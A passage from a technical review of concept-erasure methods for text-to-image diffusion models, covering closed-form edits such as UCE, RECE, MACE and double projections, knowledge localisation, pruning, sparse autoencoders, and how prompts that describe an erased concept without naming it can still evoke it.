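To see how the formula affects a prompt that omits the trigger, suppose embeddings have three dimensions, with perpendicular unit vectors e1, e2 and e3. The trigger "horse" is e1 and the anchor is e2. Harmless context words, such as "jockey" and "racetrack", lie along e3. W_old is the identity matrix, so it leaves every vector unchanged.

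The engineer erases e1 and preserves e3. The preserved list must also include e2, or the inverse won't exist. The second bracket in the formula is then e1e1ᵀ + e2e2ᵀ + e3e3ᵀ, which is the identity, so its inverse is the identity too. What remains is

W = e2e1ᵀ + e2e2ᵀ + e3e3ᵀ

This matrix has rows (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It leaves e2 and e3 unchanged and sends e1 to e2, so the direct prompt "horse" now produces exactly the anchor's output.

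Suppose the description "a jockey leaning forward on the last bend of the racetrack" has the embedding 0.3e1 + 0.95e3. It contains a little of "horse" because jockeys are associated with horses, but most of it is context. The edited matrix turns it into 0.3e2 + 0.95e3. The e3 part, which accounts for about 91% of the vector's squared length, is unchanged. The rest of the denoiser is also unchanged, and it was trained on pictures in which a jockey on a racetrack is nearly always on a horse.

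These invented numbers illustrate the assumption that a concept reaches the image through these two matrices, along the direction of its name. Real embeddings overlap, a prompt has many of them, and no single vector represents a whole description. Later work also found that much of a model's visual knowledge is stored elsewhere. If the assumption fails, the preserved list adds to the problem, because keeping the output for "jockey" also keeps whatever the word evokes. Moving "jockey" to the erased list would remove jockeys along with the horses. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that includes UCE and MACE, tests how erased models respond to real prompts that evoke a concept without naming it.

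### How much UCE can erase

When the prompt does name the target, UCE works well. Gandikota and colleagues repeated ESD's test on ten kinds of object, erasing one at a time with no named concepts on the preserved list. Recognition of the erased object fell to 2.6% on average, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u. For churches, which were hard to erase with ESD-u, it fell to 8.4%. Unlike ESD-u, UCE left recognition of the other nine objects at about its original level.

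The ten objects, which include a French horn and a golf ball, are very different from one another. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case of erasing single breeds of dog. After UCE removed the Chesapeake Bay retriever, recognition of that breed fell from 100% to 4%, but recognition of the other breeds also fell, from 100% to 49%.

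The number of concepts erased or preserved also affects the model's other images. From a set of 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues erased some and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, images from ordinary captions were still close in quality to the original model's, with an FID of 15.1 compared with 14.5 before any edit. With 500 erased, FID rose to 72.4 and the images no longer matched their captions well. In another experiment, they erased only ten artists and varied the length of the preserved list. The list had to include at least 500 names to leave the styles of unlisted artists almost unaffected.

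That probably explains why a later test gave such a different result. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also used UCE to erase 100 artists, but they preserved 100 others instead of 900, and FID rose to 77.7. So the formula can erase a hundred concepts at once, provided someone first supplies a long list of concepts to preserve.

### Erasing what the first edit missed

Preserving the coordinate axes conflicts with the erasure. One of the axes in the three-vector example is e1, the horse itself, so the formula has to balance sending e1 to e2 against leaving it unchanged. If the axes have a weight of 0.1, the compromise sends e1 to 0.91e2 + 0.09e1. A small part of the old output survives, and some other input might still amplify it.

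In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for inputs that still produced the erased content in models edited with UCE. After the edit, the trigger produced landscapes or unrelated pictures. But the researchers could calculate a different embedding for which the edited matrices gave nearly the same keys and values as the original matrices had given for the trigger, and this brought the erased content back. Their method, RECE, adds this embedding to the list of things to erase, applies UCE's formula again, and repeats the search on the new matrices.

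Each round harms unrelated images. Erasing the embeddings exactly as the search found them damaged these images badly, so RECE favours short embeddings, which change the matrices less. When Gong and colleagues erased nudity, after a few rounds the search no longer found embeddings that produced it, and further rounds would only have harmed the model.

On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 646 body parts in images from the original model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. Many of those prompts contain no explicit term, so the embeddings that RECE found must overlap with how people actually write. The gain against adversarial prompts was smaller. The average success rate of three attack tools fell from 64% with UCE to 48% with RECE, but the two tools that use the model's internals still succeeded about 65% of the time. RECE searches for one vector at a time, whereas an attack can alter a whole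 prompt, which may be why so many attacks still work.

### The words around the name

UCE edits the response to the trigger's own vector, but the text encoder also spreads the trigger's meaning to other tokens' vectors. Lu and colleagues showed this by replacing the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector for the marker that ends the text. Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. The end marker has no meaning of its own, but its vector depends on every word before it.

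Their method, MACE, handles this in three stages:

1. A formula like UCE's changes the response to the words around the trigger. When the target is "airplane", the other words in the prompt should produce the keys and values they would have if "sky" stood in its place. The response to "airplane" itself stays the same for now.
2. For each target, the program trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. It generates eight pictures of the target, marks where the object appears, and trains the adapter for 50 steps to reduce the attention that those regions pay to the trigger.
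3. A second formula merges the adapters. It finds one matrix that gives nearly the same output for each target as that target's own adapter would, while preserving the outputs for a set of other concepts.

The second stage trains mainly on the later denoising steps. In the early steps a portrait is a vague outline that could become anyone, so an edit there to erase Bill Clinton could affect every celebrity called Bill.

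Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to keep 100 others. A face classifier's recognition of the erased people fell from 96.5% to 4.3%, and recognition of the others fell from 93.9% to 84.6%. With only the first stage, the classifier still recognised the erased people in 67.8% of images, so the adapters account for most of the drop. Averaging the adapters instead of merging them with the formula removed the erased people almost completely, but recognition of the people meant to be kept fell to 32.2%.

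MACE also handles synonyms better than UCE. For ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, Lu and colleagues prompted each edited model with three synonyms of the erased word. CLIP recognised the object in 83.6% of the original model's images, 23.2% after UCE and 10.5% after MACE. A synonym still names the object, so this test is only weak evidence of how the methods handle descriptions. MACE loses some of the simplicity of a formula because it trains a separate adapter for each concept, which *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says requires a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues also found that the balance between erasing and preserving worsened as they went from 10 targets to 100.

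In the same celebrity test, *MACE* compared editing the keys with editing the values. Training only the key matrices left 12.7% of the erased faces recognisable. Training only the values for the same number of steps left 0.8%, but reduced recognition of the retained faces to 38.7%. Training both gave the best balance. *STAGE* (2026), which applies three closed-form editors to a model that generates 3D objects from text, found that editing the keys alone erased almost nothing. The two results are compatible because MACE's adapters train directly on attention weights, which depend on the keys, while UCE-style edits redirect what a word contributes, which depends mainly on the values.

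### Preserving exactly instead of approximately

Least squares minimises total error, so UCE can leave a moderate error on one preserved concept if this reduces the errors elsewhere. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (CVPR 2026) compares this to fitting a straight line to scattered points, where the best line needn't pass through any of them. The paper also proves that the disturbance to a preserved concept has a lower limit that depends on how strongly the concept correlates with the target.

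The paper's remedy is to make preservation a condition that the edit must satisfy. Write the new matrix as W_old + D, where D is the change. The condition is Dp = 0 for every preserved embedding p. For a single target c, let q be the part of c that is perpendicular to all the preserved embeddings. The smallest change that satisfies the condition and still sends c to the output of its anchor a is

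D = W_old(a − c)qᵀ / ‖q‖²

Every preserved p is perpendicular to q, so qᵀp = 0 and the formula leaves its output unchanged. For the target c, qᵀc = ‖q‖², so the fraction becomes 1 and the new output is W_old c + W_old(a − c) = W_old a.

This is the second of the two projections in the name, and the first chooses the anchor. The engineer supplies several safe concepts instead of picking a word such as "animal", and the method uses the combination of them closest to the target. A closer anchor makes a − c shorter, so the matrix changes less.

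If q is short, the target lies almost entirely within the space of preserved concepts. Dividing by ‖q‖² then produces a large change, which could affect concepts that aren't on the list. For long lists, the method can therefore protect only the main directions, leaving small errors in the rest.

With the same anchor and preserved list, the three-vector example gives the same matrix as before, so the jockey's description passes through as it did under UCE. Stricter preservation reduces collateral damage, but it can't help with indirect prompts, because it guarantees that words evoking the target keep their original outputs.

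In tests on the ten objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, recognition of the erased object fell from 85.9% to 0.8% with double projections and to 7.8% with UCE. Recognition of the other objects fell by 2.4 percentage points with double projections and by 6.7 with UCE. Golf balls were still recognisable in 56% of images after erasure with UCE, though Gandikota and colleagues had reported 0.8%, so the outcome must depend heavily on how each team set up the edit.

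Preservation still wasn't perfect because the guarantee applies to single vectors, and the vectors that reach the edited matrices also contain information about each word's position and the surrounding words. In FLUX.1, the researchers avoided the problem with position by applying the formulas to the embedding layers instead of the attention blocks. In tests where every prompt named the object, recognition of the erased objects fell from 90.6% to 1.0% with double projections and to 23.9% with UCE, while recognition of the other objects fell by 0.6 and 2.2 points, respectively.

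Other researchers have changed the formula. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that adding a correction to the old matrix, as UCE does, imposes a geometric limit on how precisely a method can erase and preserve concepts. *Empty SPACE* (2026) applies the closed-form update repeatedly and produces a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

These formula-based edits take seconds, while methods that train the model take many minutes. On one graphics card, Gong and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds for UCE and 3.4 for RECE, compared with 23 minutes for Concept Ablation and 62 minutes for ESD. The double-projection paper reports different times for UCE (7.2 seconds) and ESD (11 minutes), along with 7.4 seconds for its own method and 91 minutes for Adaptive Guided Erasure.

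### Erasing one concept after another

Fast edits would be most useful to a publisher that receives removal requests one at a time, but most tests erase the whole list in a single edit. Wu, Lu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 a hundred times in a row in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026). Each edit started from the weights left by the previous one, removed one celebrity and redirected the name to "person". The list of people to preserve stayed the same.

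A model that answers questions about images then tried to name the person in each picture. The last column gives the FID between the edited and unedited models' images for 1,000 unrelated captions. SPEED, a 2025 method, combines UCE's least squares with a constraint like the one in double projections, and CEASE is Wu and colleagues' proposed method.

| After 100 successive edits | Erased people recognised (%) | Preserved people recognised (%) | FID on unrelated captions |
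|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0 | 70.6 | 0 |
| ESD | 23.0 | 12.9 | 61.5 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 241.4 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 616.5 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 46.2 |

Models edited with UCE or RECE no longer draw recognisable people at all, which makes the erasure appear perfect. Their pictures are black or full of noise, even for prompts unrelated to celebrities. *SPEED* (2025) protects the people on its list much better, but its images for unrelated captions also deteriorate badly.

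Small errors from many edits can add up. Each edit changes a matrix by αβᵀ, where α and β are vectors. For any embedding c, this shifts the output in the direction α by an amount that depends on the overlap between β and c. Suppose each of 100 edits shifts the output for an unrelated word by 0.1. The total shift is √100 × 0.1 = 1 if the shifts are perpendicular to one another, and 100 × 0.1 = 10 if they all point the same way.

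The shared anchor makes this worse because every edit redirects a name to "person", and SPEED's constraints don't prevent the edit from also changing the response to "person" itself. Those changes accumulate and affect any prompt whose embedding overlaps with "person". They can also damage earlier erasures, so that a celebrity's name produces noise instead of a generic portrait.

CEASE adds two constraints to SPEED. No edit may change the output for the anchor, and when earlier edits have noticeably affected the current target, the new change must be perpendicular to their main output directions. The first constraint alone reduced FID on unrelated captions from 107.2 to 48.6, the second alone to 59.7, and both together to 46.2. Interference doesn't fully explain the loss of image quality, though. By the researchers' measure, UCE ended with slightly less interference than CEASE on unrelated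 captions, but its images were far worse.

Results for other kinds of target were similar. After 100 edits with CEASE to remove objects and characters, recognition of the erased ones fell from 80.2% to 11.8%, and recognition of the preserved ones fell from 78.6% to 71.0%. Wu and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion models, in sequences of at most 100 edits.

A publisher that keeps the original weights could avoid the chain of edits by recalculating one joint edit for the whole list whenever a request arrives, which takes only seconds. But joint edits also have a limit, since UCE produced poor images after erasing 500 artists.

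## Where concepts are stored, and edits aimed at those places

Formula-based edits assume that a concept reaches the image through the key and value matrices. Starting in 2023, several teams instead tried to find where a model stores its knowledge of a concept and edit that place.

### Causal tracing

Researchers had already used causal tracing to look for facts inside language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a caption such as "a photo of a dog in a forest", the procedure has four steps:

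1. Generate a picture normally and record every layer's output at every denoising step.
2. Add random noise to the embedding of "dog" and generate again. The picture no longer shows a dog.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but at every denoising step replace one layer's output with the output recorded in the normal run.
4. Use CLIP to score how well the new picture matches the original caption.

A high score means that restoring that one layer was enough to bring the dog back, and the researchers call such a layer causal. They set the cut-off score by having people judge pictures from ten prompts for each kind of attribute. They then tested all 70 layers of the U-Net on hundreds of captions about objects, artistic styles, colours and actions. In the text encoder, which has 12 blocks of two layers each, they restored a single layer at a single token each time.

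Causal layers were spread throughout the U-Net, more densely in the half that expands the latent, and their positions depended on the attribute. Most of the effect came from self-attention layers and residual blocks, which consist mainly of convolutions. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back an artist's style but not an object, a colour or an action. The cross-attention layers, where most erasure methods make their changes, had little effect, except for one in the middle of the network that mattered only for actions.

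The text encoder, by contrast, had only one causal state, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). The procedure may partly explain this. That layer comes directly after the corrupted embedding, so a repair there benefits every later layer, whereas a repair at a later layer comes after the noise has spread to other tokens.

The U-Net results show where information about the dog passes through the network, but not necessarily which weights hold it. Halfway through a normal run, the latent already looks somewhat like a dog, and so do the recorded layer outputs. Copying one of these outputs into the corrupted run can therefore bring back the dog even if that layer's own weights contain nothing specific to dogs.

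Another experiment by Basu and colleagues is relevant to prompts that avoid the name. They restored a single residual block in the contracting half of the U-Net and replaced the entire caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after it. The model still produced the right object. They published selected pictures and no success rate, but the pictures show that the later layers can complete an object without usable text once the partly formed image indicates what it is.

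### Editing one matrix in the text encoder

The same researchers built an edit, Diff-QuickFix, for the one place in the text encoder that tracing had identified. It changes the output matrix W of the first self-attention layer, which transforms the result of the attention step. Given pairs of phrases, such as "Van Gogh" and a generic substitute, it uses TIME's formula to change W so that its output at the last token of the first phrase moves towards the old matrix's output for the second phrase. The edit takes less than a second, while ESD and Concept Ablation take about a thousand times as long. Basu and colleagues measured erasure by the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the erased concept, and Diff-QuickFix's results were comparable to those of the two slower methods. Applying the edit to any of the other 11 self-attention layers hardly changed the pictures.

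They also removed 50 artists at once, which lowered the average similarity between the pictures and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. When the unedited model drew Donald Trump as president, the pictures scored 0.22 against a caption naming Joe Biden, so 0.21 is probably close to no match.

The edit blocked some indirect prompts. After the removal of Van Gogh, "a house in the style of Dutch artist with one ear" no longer produced his style, and neither did a misspelling of his name. But "Starry night painting" still produced it, as it had after Concept Ablation. The researchers point out that this prompt shares no tokens with "Van Gogh", but neither does the description of the one-eared artist, so that can't be the whole explanation. A famous painting's title is probably tied much more closely to its appearance than a description of the painter is. In another test, they redirected the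 Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal, and prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. These were single examples, but the researchers acknowledged the underlying concern that the edit leaves the concept in the U-Net.

### Which layers need the word

Diff-QuickFix depends on the text encoder having a single causal state, which only some models have. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found one in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in SDXL, a larger model with two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strongly causal layer. The researchers concluded that a single causal state appears only when a model uses one CLIP text encoder on its own. FLUX.1, which came out later, combines CLIP with T5, so it probably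 lacks one as well.

LocoGen tests which cross-attention layers control a concept by sending a few neighbouring layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while the chosen ones receive a prompt that mentions only a painting. If his style disappears from the image, the chosen layers control it. LocoGen tries every run of neighbouring layers and looks for the shortest one that removes the style.

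In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two of the 16 cross-attention layers controlled objects and another two controlled style. In SDXL, five of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled objects and three controlled style. Five people compared pictures from the normal and altered runs and confirmed the expected change about 93% of the time.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that cross-attention layers are mostly not causal, because the two tests measure different things. Tracing measures whether one layer's output is enough to restore a concept after the word has been corrupted, while LocoGen measures whether the concept disappears when a few layers no longer receive the word. A few cross-attention layers can pass on the word "horse" while self-attention and residual blocks produce most of the animal's image. An edit to cross-attention can therefore succeed on every prompt that contains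 "horse" without changing the layers that produce the image.

Basu and colleagues then applied a closed-form edit, LocoEdit, only to the layers that LocoGen identified. It removed styles and altered objects in the Stable Diffusion models and SDXL, and they report that it worked better than editing every cross-attention layer. It failed on DeepFloyd, where the controlling layers changed with the prompt, starting at layer 6 for "the British Monarch" and at layer 12 for "the President of the United States". In DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder, each token's representation also includes information from the words after it, so an edit to the last token of the target's name misses information about the target held in tokens outside the name.

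### Blocks of a diffusion transformer

Testing every group of layers takes a lot of computation in a large diffusion transformer. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, instead calculate how much the target's tokens add to the image in each block. For text token j and image position i, the attention contribution is

‖ Σₕ aₕ vₕ Wₕ ‖

The sum runs over the attention heads, which each compute attention separately and in parallel. In head h, aₕ is the attention weight from position i to token j, vₕ is the token's value and Wₕ is the head's output matrix. The attention weight alone would be misleading, because a token with a large weight adds little if its value is small. With a single head, a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.2 contributes 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3.

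The method averages the contributions over image positions, prompts and random starting points, and ranks the blocks. To check the ranking, the researchers generate a picture from a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert" but give the highest-ranked blocks the same prompt with "a character" in place of "the Batman". In FLUX, where the text vectors change from block to block, they run both prompts and copy the text vectors from the "a character" run into the highest-ranked blocks of the "Batman" run.

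They first applied this to PixArt-α, a model with 28 transformer blocks that still receives its text through cross-attention. Withholding the artist's name from four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of artists. Picasso typically needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh around twelve. In FLUX, changing relatively few blocks removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities, but animals were much harder to remove. Animals appear in many training pictures and settings, which may be why more of the model is involved in drawing them.

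The ranking was nearly as good as an exhaustive search and took about one twenty-eighth of the computation. In PixArt-α, the six highest-ranked blocks lowered a style-similarity score from 0.848 to 0.778, while the best run of six neighbouring blocks, found by exhaustive search, lowered it to 0.767.

Zarei and colleagues then used the ranking to limit fine-tuning. They took the 30 artists whose styles PixArt-α reproduces best and redirected each one to an anchor, as in Concept Ablation, but trained only five of the 28 blocks. After 200 training steps, this removed the styles about as well as training the whole model, with less damage to other styles and to general image quality. It also ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. A style that depends on more than five blocks might still disappear, because training can make the five blocks counteract what the others add, whereas the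 swap test only withholds the name. The evaluation used prompts that named the artist, so it gives little evidence about whether editing fewer blocks works better or worse on prompts that describe the style without the name.

### Pruning individual weights

An edit can also target single weights. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) sets selected weights to zero in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with no training. These layers follow the attention layers and process each position of the latent separately, without taking the text as input.

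It compares two sets of prompts, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", and gives each weight an importance score for each set:

importance = |weight| × size of the input it receives over all the prompts

Suppose a weight is −0.5 and its input has size 6 for the Van Gogh prompts and 2 for the plain ones, so its scores are 3 and 1. ConceptPrune removes the weight if its Van Gogh score is among the highest few per cent in its row of the matrix and is higher than its plain score. The second condition keeps weights that matter for drawing the cat in any style. The method usually collects weights from only the first ten of 50 denoising steps. The weights it removes make up about 0.12% of the model.

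The table compares the results with those of ESD and UCE. The first two columns use the ten-object test from the ESD paper, and the third gives the reduction in images with exposed body parts generated from the I2P prompts. The last column gives the percentage of adversarial prompts from one attack tool that brought back Van Gogh's style after it was erased.

| Method | Erased object recognised (%) | Other objects recognised (%) | Reduction on I2P (%) | Van Gogh attack success (%) |
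|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.5 | 66.9 | 88.0 | 32 |
| UCE | 2.7 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 94 |
| ConceptPrune | 1.8 | 80.4 | 94.1 | 2 |

UCE and ConceptPrune perform about equally well when the prompt names the object. ConceptPrune does better on I2P, where many prompts contain no explicit term, and by a much wider margin against attacks on Van Gogh's style. One would expect this if UCE mainly changes how the model responds to a name, while pruning disables part of the model that produces the picture. But pruning didn't remove everything, since the same attack tool still succeeded 65% of the time after nudity was erased, compared with 93% for UCE.

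The pruned weights are also used for other concepts, so when Chavhan and colleagues erased the English springer spaniel, some related breeds disappeared as well. They warn that erasing a very large number of objects may lower image quality in general. In 2024, Basu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the cross-attention layers that control style. Switching off 50 to 100 of 1,280 neurons removed an artist's style, and switching off more removed more of it but made the pictures worse.

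### Switching off learned features

One reason for this side damage is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that tries to separate them. It takes a vector x of activations from the model and converts it into a much longer vector z, in which only a few entries are non-zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Each entry of z is called a feature and has its own column in W_dec, so the reconstruction is a sum of a few columns, each multiplied by its feature's activation. If one column represents butterflies, lowering its feature's activation reduces the butterfly component of the sum and leaves the other columns unchanged.

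Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained two sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for styles and one for objects. Each autoencoder took its input from the output of a single cross-attention block, which has a vector of 1,280 numbers at each position. Training used activations from all 50 denoising steps for about 80,000 prompts, without concept labels.

To find the features for a concept afterwards, the researchers calculated

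score = share of activation with the concept − share of activation without it

A feature that accounts for 4% of all activation in butterfly pictures and 0.1% in other pictures scores 3.9 percentage points. Very few features scored highly, and the method selected about two per object. During generation, whenever a selected feature is more active than usual, the method multiplies its activation by a negative number, which subtracts the concept rather than just leaving it out. The decoder then turns the result back into ordinary activations for the next block.

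Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 50 styles with 20 objects. SalUn, one of the methods they compared it with, fine-tunes only the weights most sensitive to the concept being erased.

| Method and target | Target no longer recognised (%) | Others of the same kind recognised (%) | The other kind recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, style | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 |
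| SalUn, style | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| SAeUron, style | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| ESD, object | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| SalUn, object | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SAeUron, object | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |

SAeUron worked very well on styles, but SalUn did better on all three measures for objects. Removing an object with SAeUron also made the picture's style unrecognisable in nearly a quarter of cases, so object features may be harder to isolate.

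SAeUron might work on indirect prompts, because its features respond to the partly formed picture as well as to the text. Stable Diffusion makes one of its two noise predictions with an empty prompt, and the features also identified objects during that prediction. Butterfly features were active on the butterfly and inactive on the background, whatever the style. A horse feature might therefore detect the horse forming under a jockey even if the prompt doesn't include the word "horse". But every test prompt in the benchmark had the form "An image of {object} in {style} style", so the results don't show whether this happens.

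SAeUron leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the added part, as with Safe Latent Diffusion. It adds about 10% to generation time and works less well on concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data.

Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, placed the autoencoder in the text encoder instead. They reason that small changes to the U-Net can have unexpected effects because it is complex and runs many times per picture. They also reason that removing a concept from the text embedding is enough to keep it out of the picture. Their method finds the features most active for the target concept, excludes any that are also active for a set of ordinary concepts, and turns down the rest. For example, "nudity" and "person" share features related to the human body, which the method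 leaves unchanged.

The autoencoder also helps determine when the edit is applied. If it reconstructs an embedding accurately, the method treats the target as present and uses the edited version. Otherwise it uses the original. In a test with 50 erased celebrities, the reconstruction error clearly separated them from 100 other celebrities, 100 artistic styles and ordinary captions.

Editing the text is enough when the text contains the concept, but the description of the jockey may contain few horse features to weaken. The reconstruction test could make this worse because it would leave unedited any description that differs enough from the target's name.

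Later work has focused on making the features cleaner. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the autoencoder with supervision so that particular features correspond to particular concepts. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training term that separates the patterns of features for different concepts. Both should reduce side effects, but a cleaner feature helps with an indirect prompt only if the prompt activates it.

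### From location to erasure

All these edits are based on the inference that if restoring or changing a certain place in the model affects a concept, the concept is stored there and editing that place will erase it. Researchers have tested parts of this reasoning directly, with poor results.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best at the layers where causal tracing locates a fact. They used GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. For each of 652 facts, they traced how strongly each layer was involved and then edited the fact at various layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at the layer that a standard editing method uses, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised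 this only to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing facts than for replacing them.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit to one layer can override information stored in another. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer held the fact. The same applies to cross-attention edits in image models.

Diff-QuickFix is limited as a counterexample because its comparison covered only self-attention layers. Among those, editing the one causal layer worked and editing the others didn't. *ReFACT* (2023) describes a method that changes whom a model draws as the president of the United States by editing a feed-forward layer in a CLIP text encoder, a kind of layer that tracing had not singled out. The causal layer is evidently a good place for one kind of edit, but not the only place where an edit can work.

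The larger problem for indirect prompts is that tracing, swap tests and attention contributions all start from text that names the target object or style. Suppose the word "horse" affects the picture through blocks 6 and 7, while "jockey" and "racetrack" lead to a horse through blocks 10 to 12, where self-attention fills in an animal under a rider-like shape. Starting from "a photo of a horse", all three procedures would point to blocks 6 and 7. An edit there would pass every test that uses the word "horse", but the search would not have examined blocks 10 to 12.

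In these studies, the prompts that most closely resemble indirect prompts are those for "facts", such as "the President of the United States", which evoke a person without naming them. In SDXL, the layers that controlled such facts began at layer 45, while those for objects began at layer 15. The comparison is imperfect because the kind of concept changes along with the wording, but it gives no reason to assume that all prompts for an image depend on the same layers.

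An edit is more likely to work on indirect prompts if it acts on the developing picture, as ConceptPrune does in the feed-forward layers and SAeUron does through picture features. ConceptPrune's result on I2P is consistent with this, as is the earlier finding that ESD-u did better than ESD-x on that benchmark. But both ConceptPrune and SAeUron select what to remove based on activations from prompts that name the target, so they will miss weights or features that matter only when the concept arises from its context.

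The most direct test of locality uses individual training pictures that a model has memorised and can reproduce almost exactly. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) argued that these memories occupy a small, possibly unique part of the model, because the neurons identified from different sets of memorised pictures largely overlapped, and pruning those neurons prevented the copying. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, tested whether pruning had removed the pictures. Before pruning, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced 98% of the memorised pictures from their original captions. Two pruning methods cut this to 20% and 0%, but with other text embeddings, found by optimisation, the pruned models reproduced 99% and 72% respectively. The same search didn't make the model copy pictures it hadn't memorised, so it wasn't just forcing arbitrary images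 out of the model.

They then tested whether these embeddings had anything in common by starting the search for one picture from 100 random points. All 100 searches ended in embeddings that reproduced the picture, but the embeddings remained widely scattered. The activations these embeddings caused inside the network differed about as much as those for 100 different memorised pictures. The pruning methods also selected different weights depending on which embedding they started from, and one method's selections overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. Pruning ten times as many weights with that method removed the pictures but badly damaged the model's other output.

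If even one memorised picture has no single location, a concept such as "horse", which appears in countless pictures and contexts, seems unlikely to have one. Kowalczuk and colleagues treat the two problems as distinct, though. A memorised picture is much narrower than a concept, and an optimised embedding isn't something a person would write. Their remedy doesn't depend on finding a location. They fine-tuned all of the denoiser's weights on many different embeddings that led to each picture, and the share that the search could recover fell to 2%. Training only small adapters didn't work.

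## Prompts that describe the concept without naming it

In the three-vector example, which used invented numbers, a model with the word "horse" erased still responded almost normally to a prompt about a jockey on a racetrack. Researchers have also measured what real models generate when a prompt describes an erased concept without naming it. The results vary with the method and the kind of concept, and some of the best scores occur only because the original model failed to generate the thing described even before erasure.

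### Why a description can be enough

One reason is that CLIP, the text encoder, gives a caption and its picture similar vectors. In its training data, captions about wagging tails and fetched sticks mostly came with pictures of dogs. "A loyal pet with a wagging tail, fetching a stick" therefore gets a vector near those of dog pictures, which are fairly near the vector for "a dog".

The denoiser has also learned which things appear together. For a given caption and noisy latent, the prediction that minimises its squared-error loss is the average noise over all the training pictures that could have led to them. A denoiser that predicted this average exactly would generate pictures in the same proportions as the training data. If 95% of the training pictures captioned "a jockey on a racetrack" contained a horse, about 95% of the pictures generated from that caption would too. The caption doesn't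 contain the word "horse", so an edit could completely remove the model's response to that word and leave the 95% unchanged.

The denoiser also uses the partly formed image. Once a crouched rider appears, it may add a horse with little guidance from the text, much as it completed objects in Basu and colleagues' experiment.

Closeness in the text encoder lets a description evoke the dog, but it also spreads part of the edit to the description, as TIME's edit to "dog" spread to puppies. An indirect prompt gets past the edit when it is strongly associated with the concept but overlaps little with the trigger. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in prompts for variants of an erased object, such as "a small red car" for "car". The less similar a prompt's CLIP vector was to the target's, the more often the edited models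 still drew the target.

In *EIUP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a prompt that produced unwanted content without naming it, and concluded that all the words contribute together. They compared each word's attention map with the region where the content appeared, and the best match was the preposition "on". Reducing the weight of "on" changed the whole figure, while reducing the weight of the word for the person changed only the face. When they added the unwanted concept's name to the attention calculation, the name's map showed the region containing that content more and more clearly as the picture formed. The concept was therefore detectable in the picture even though the prompt never mentioned it.

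Weakening every word that contributes would affect many pictures without dogs, since tails and sticks appear in those too. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) links this kind of overlap to the damage that thorough erasure does to other concepts.

### The EMMA benchmark

Most papers that introduced an erasure method tested it with prompts like "a photo of a dog". *EMMA*, which Lu Wei, Yuta Nakashima and Noa Garcia presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, also tests methods with prompts that describe the concept without naming it. It covers 206 concepts in five domains: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 company logos and the seven I2P categories of unsafe content. The benchmark also measures speed, image quality, social bias and the effect on concepts that the model should keep.

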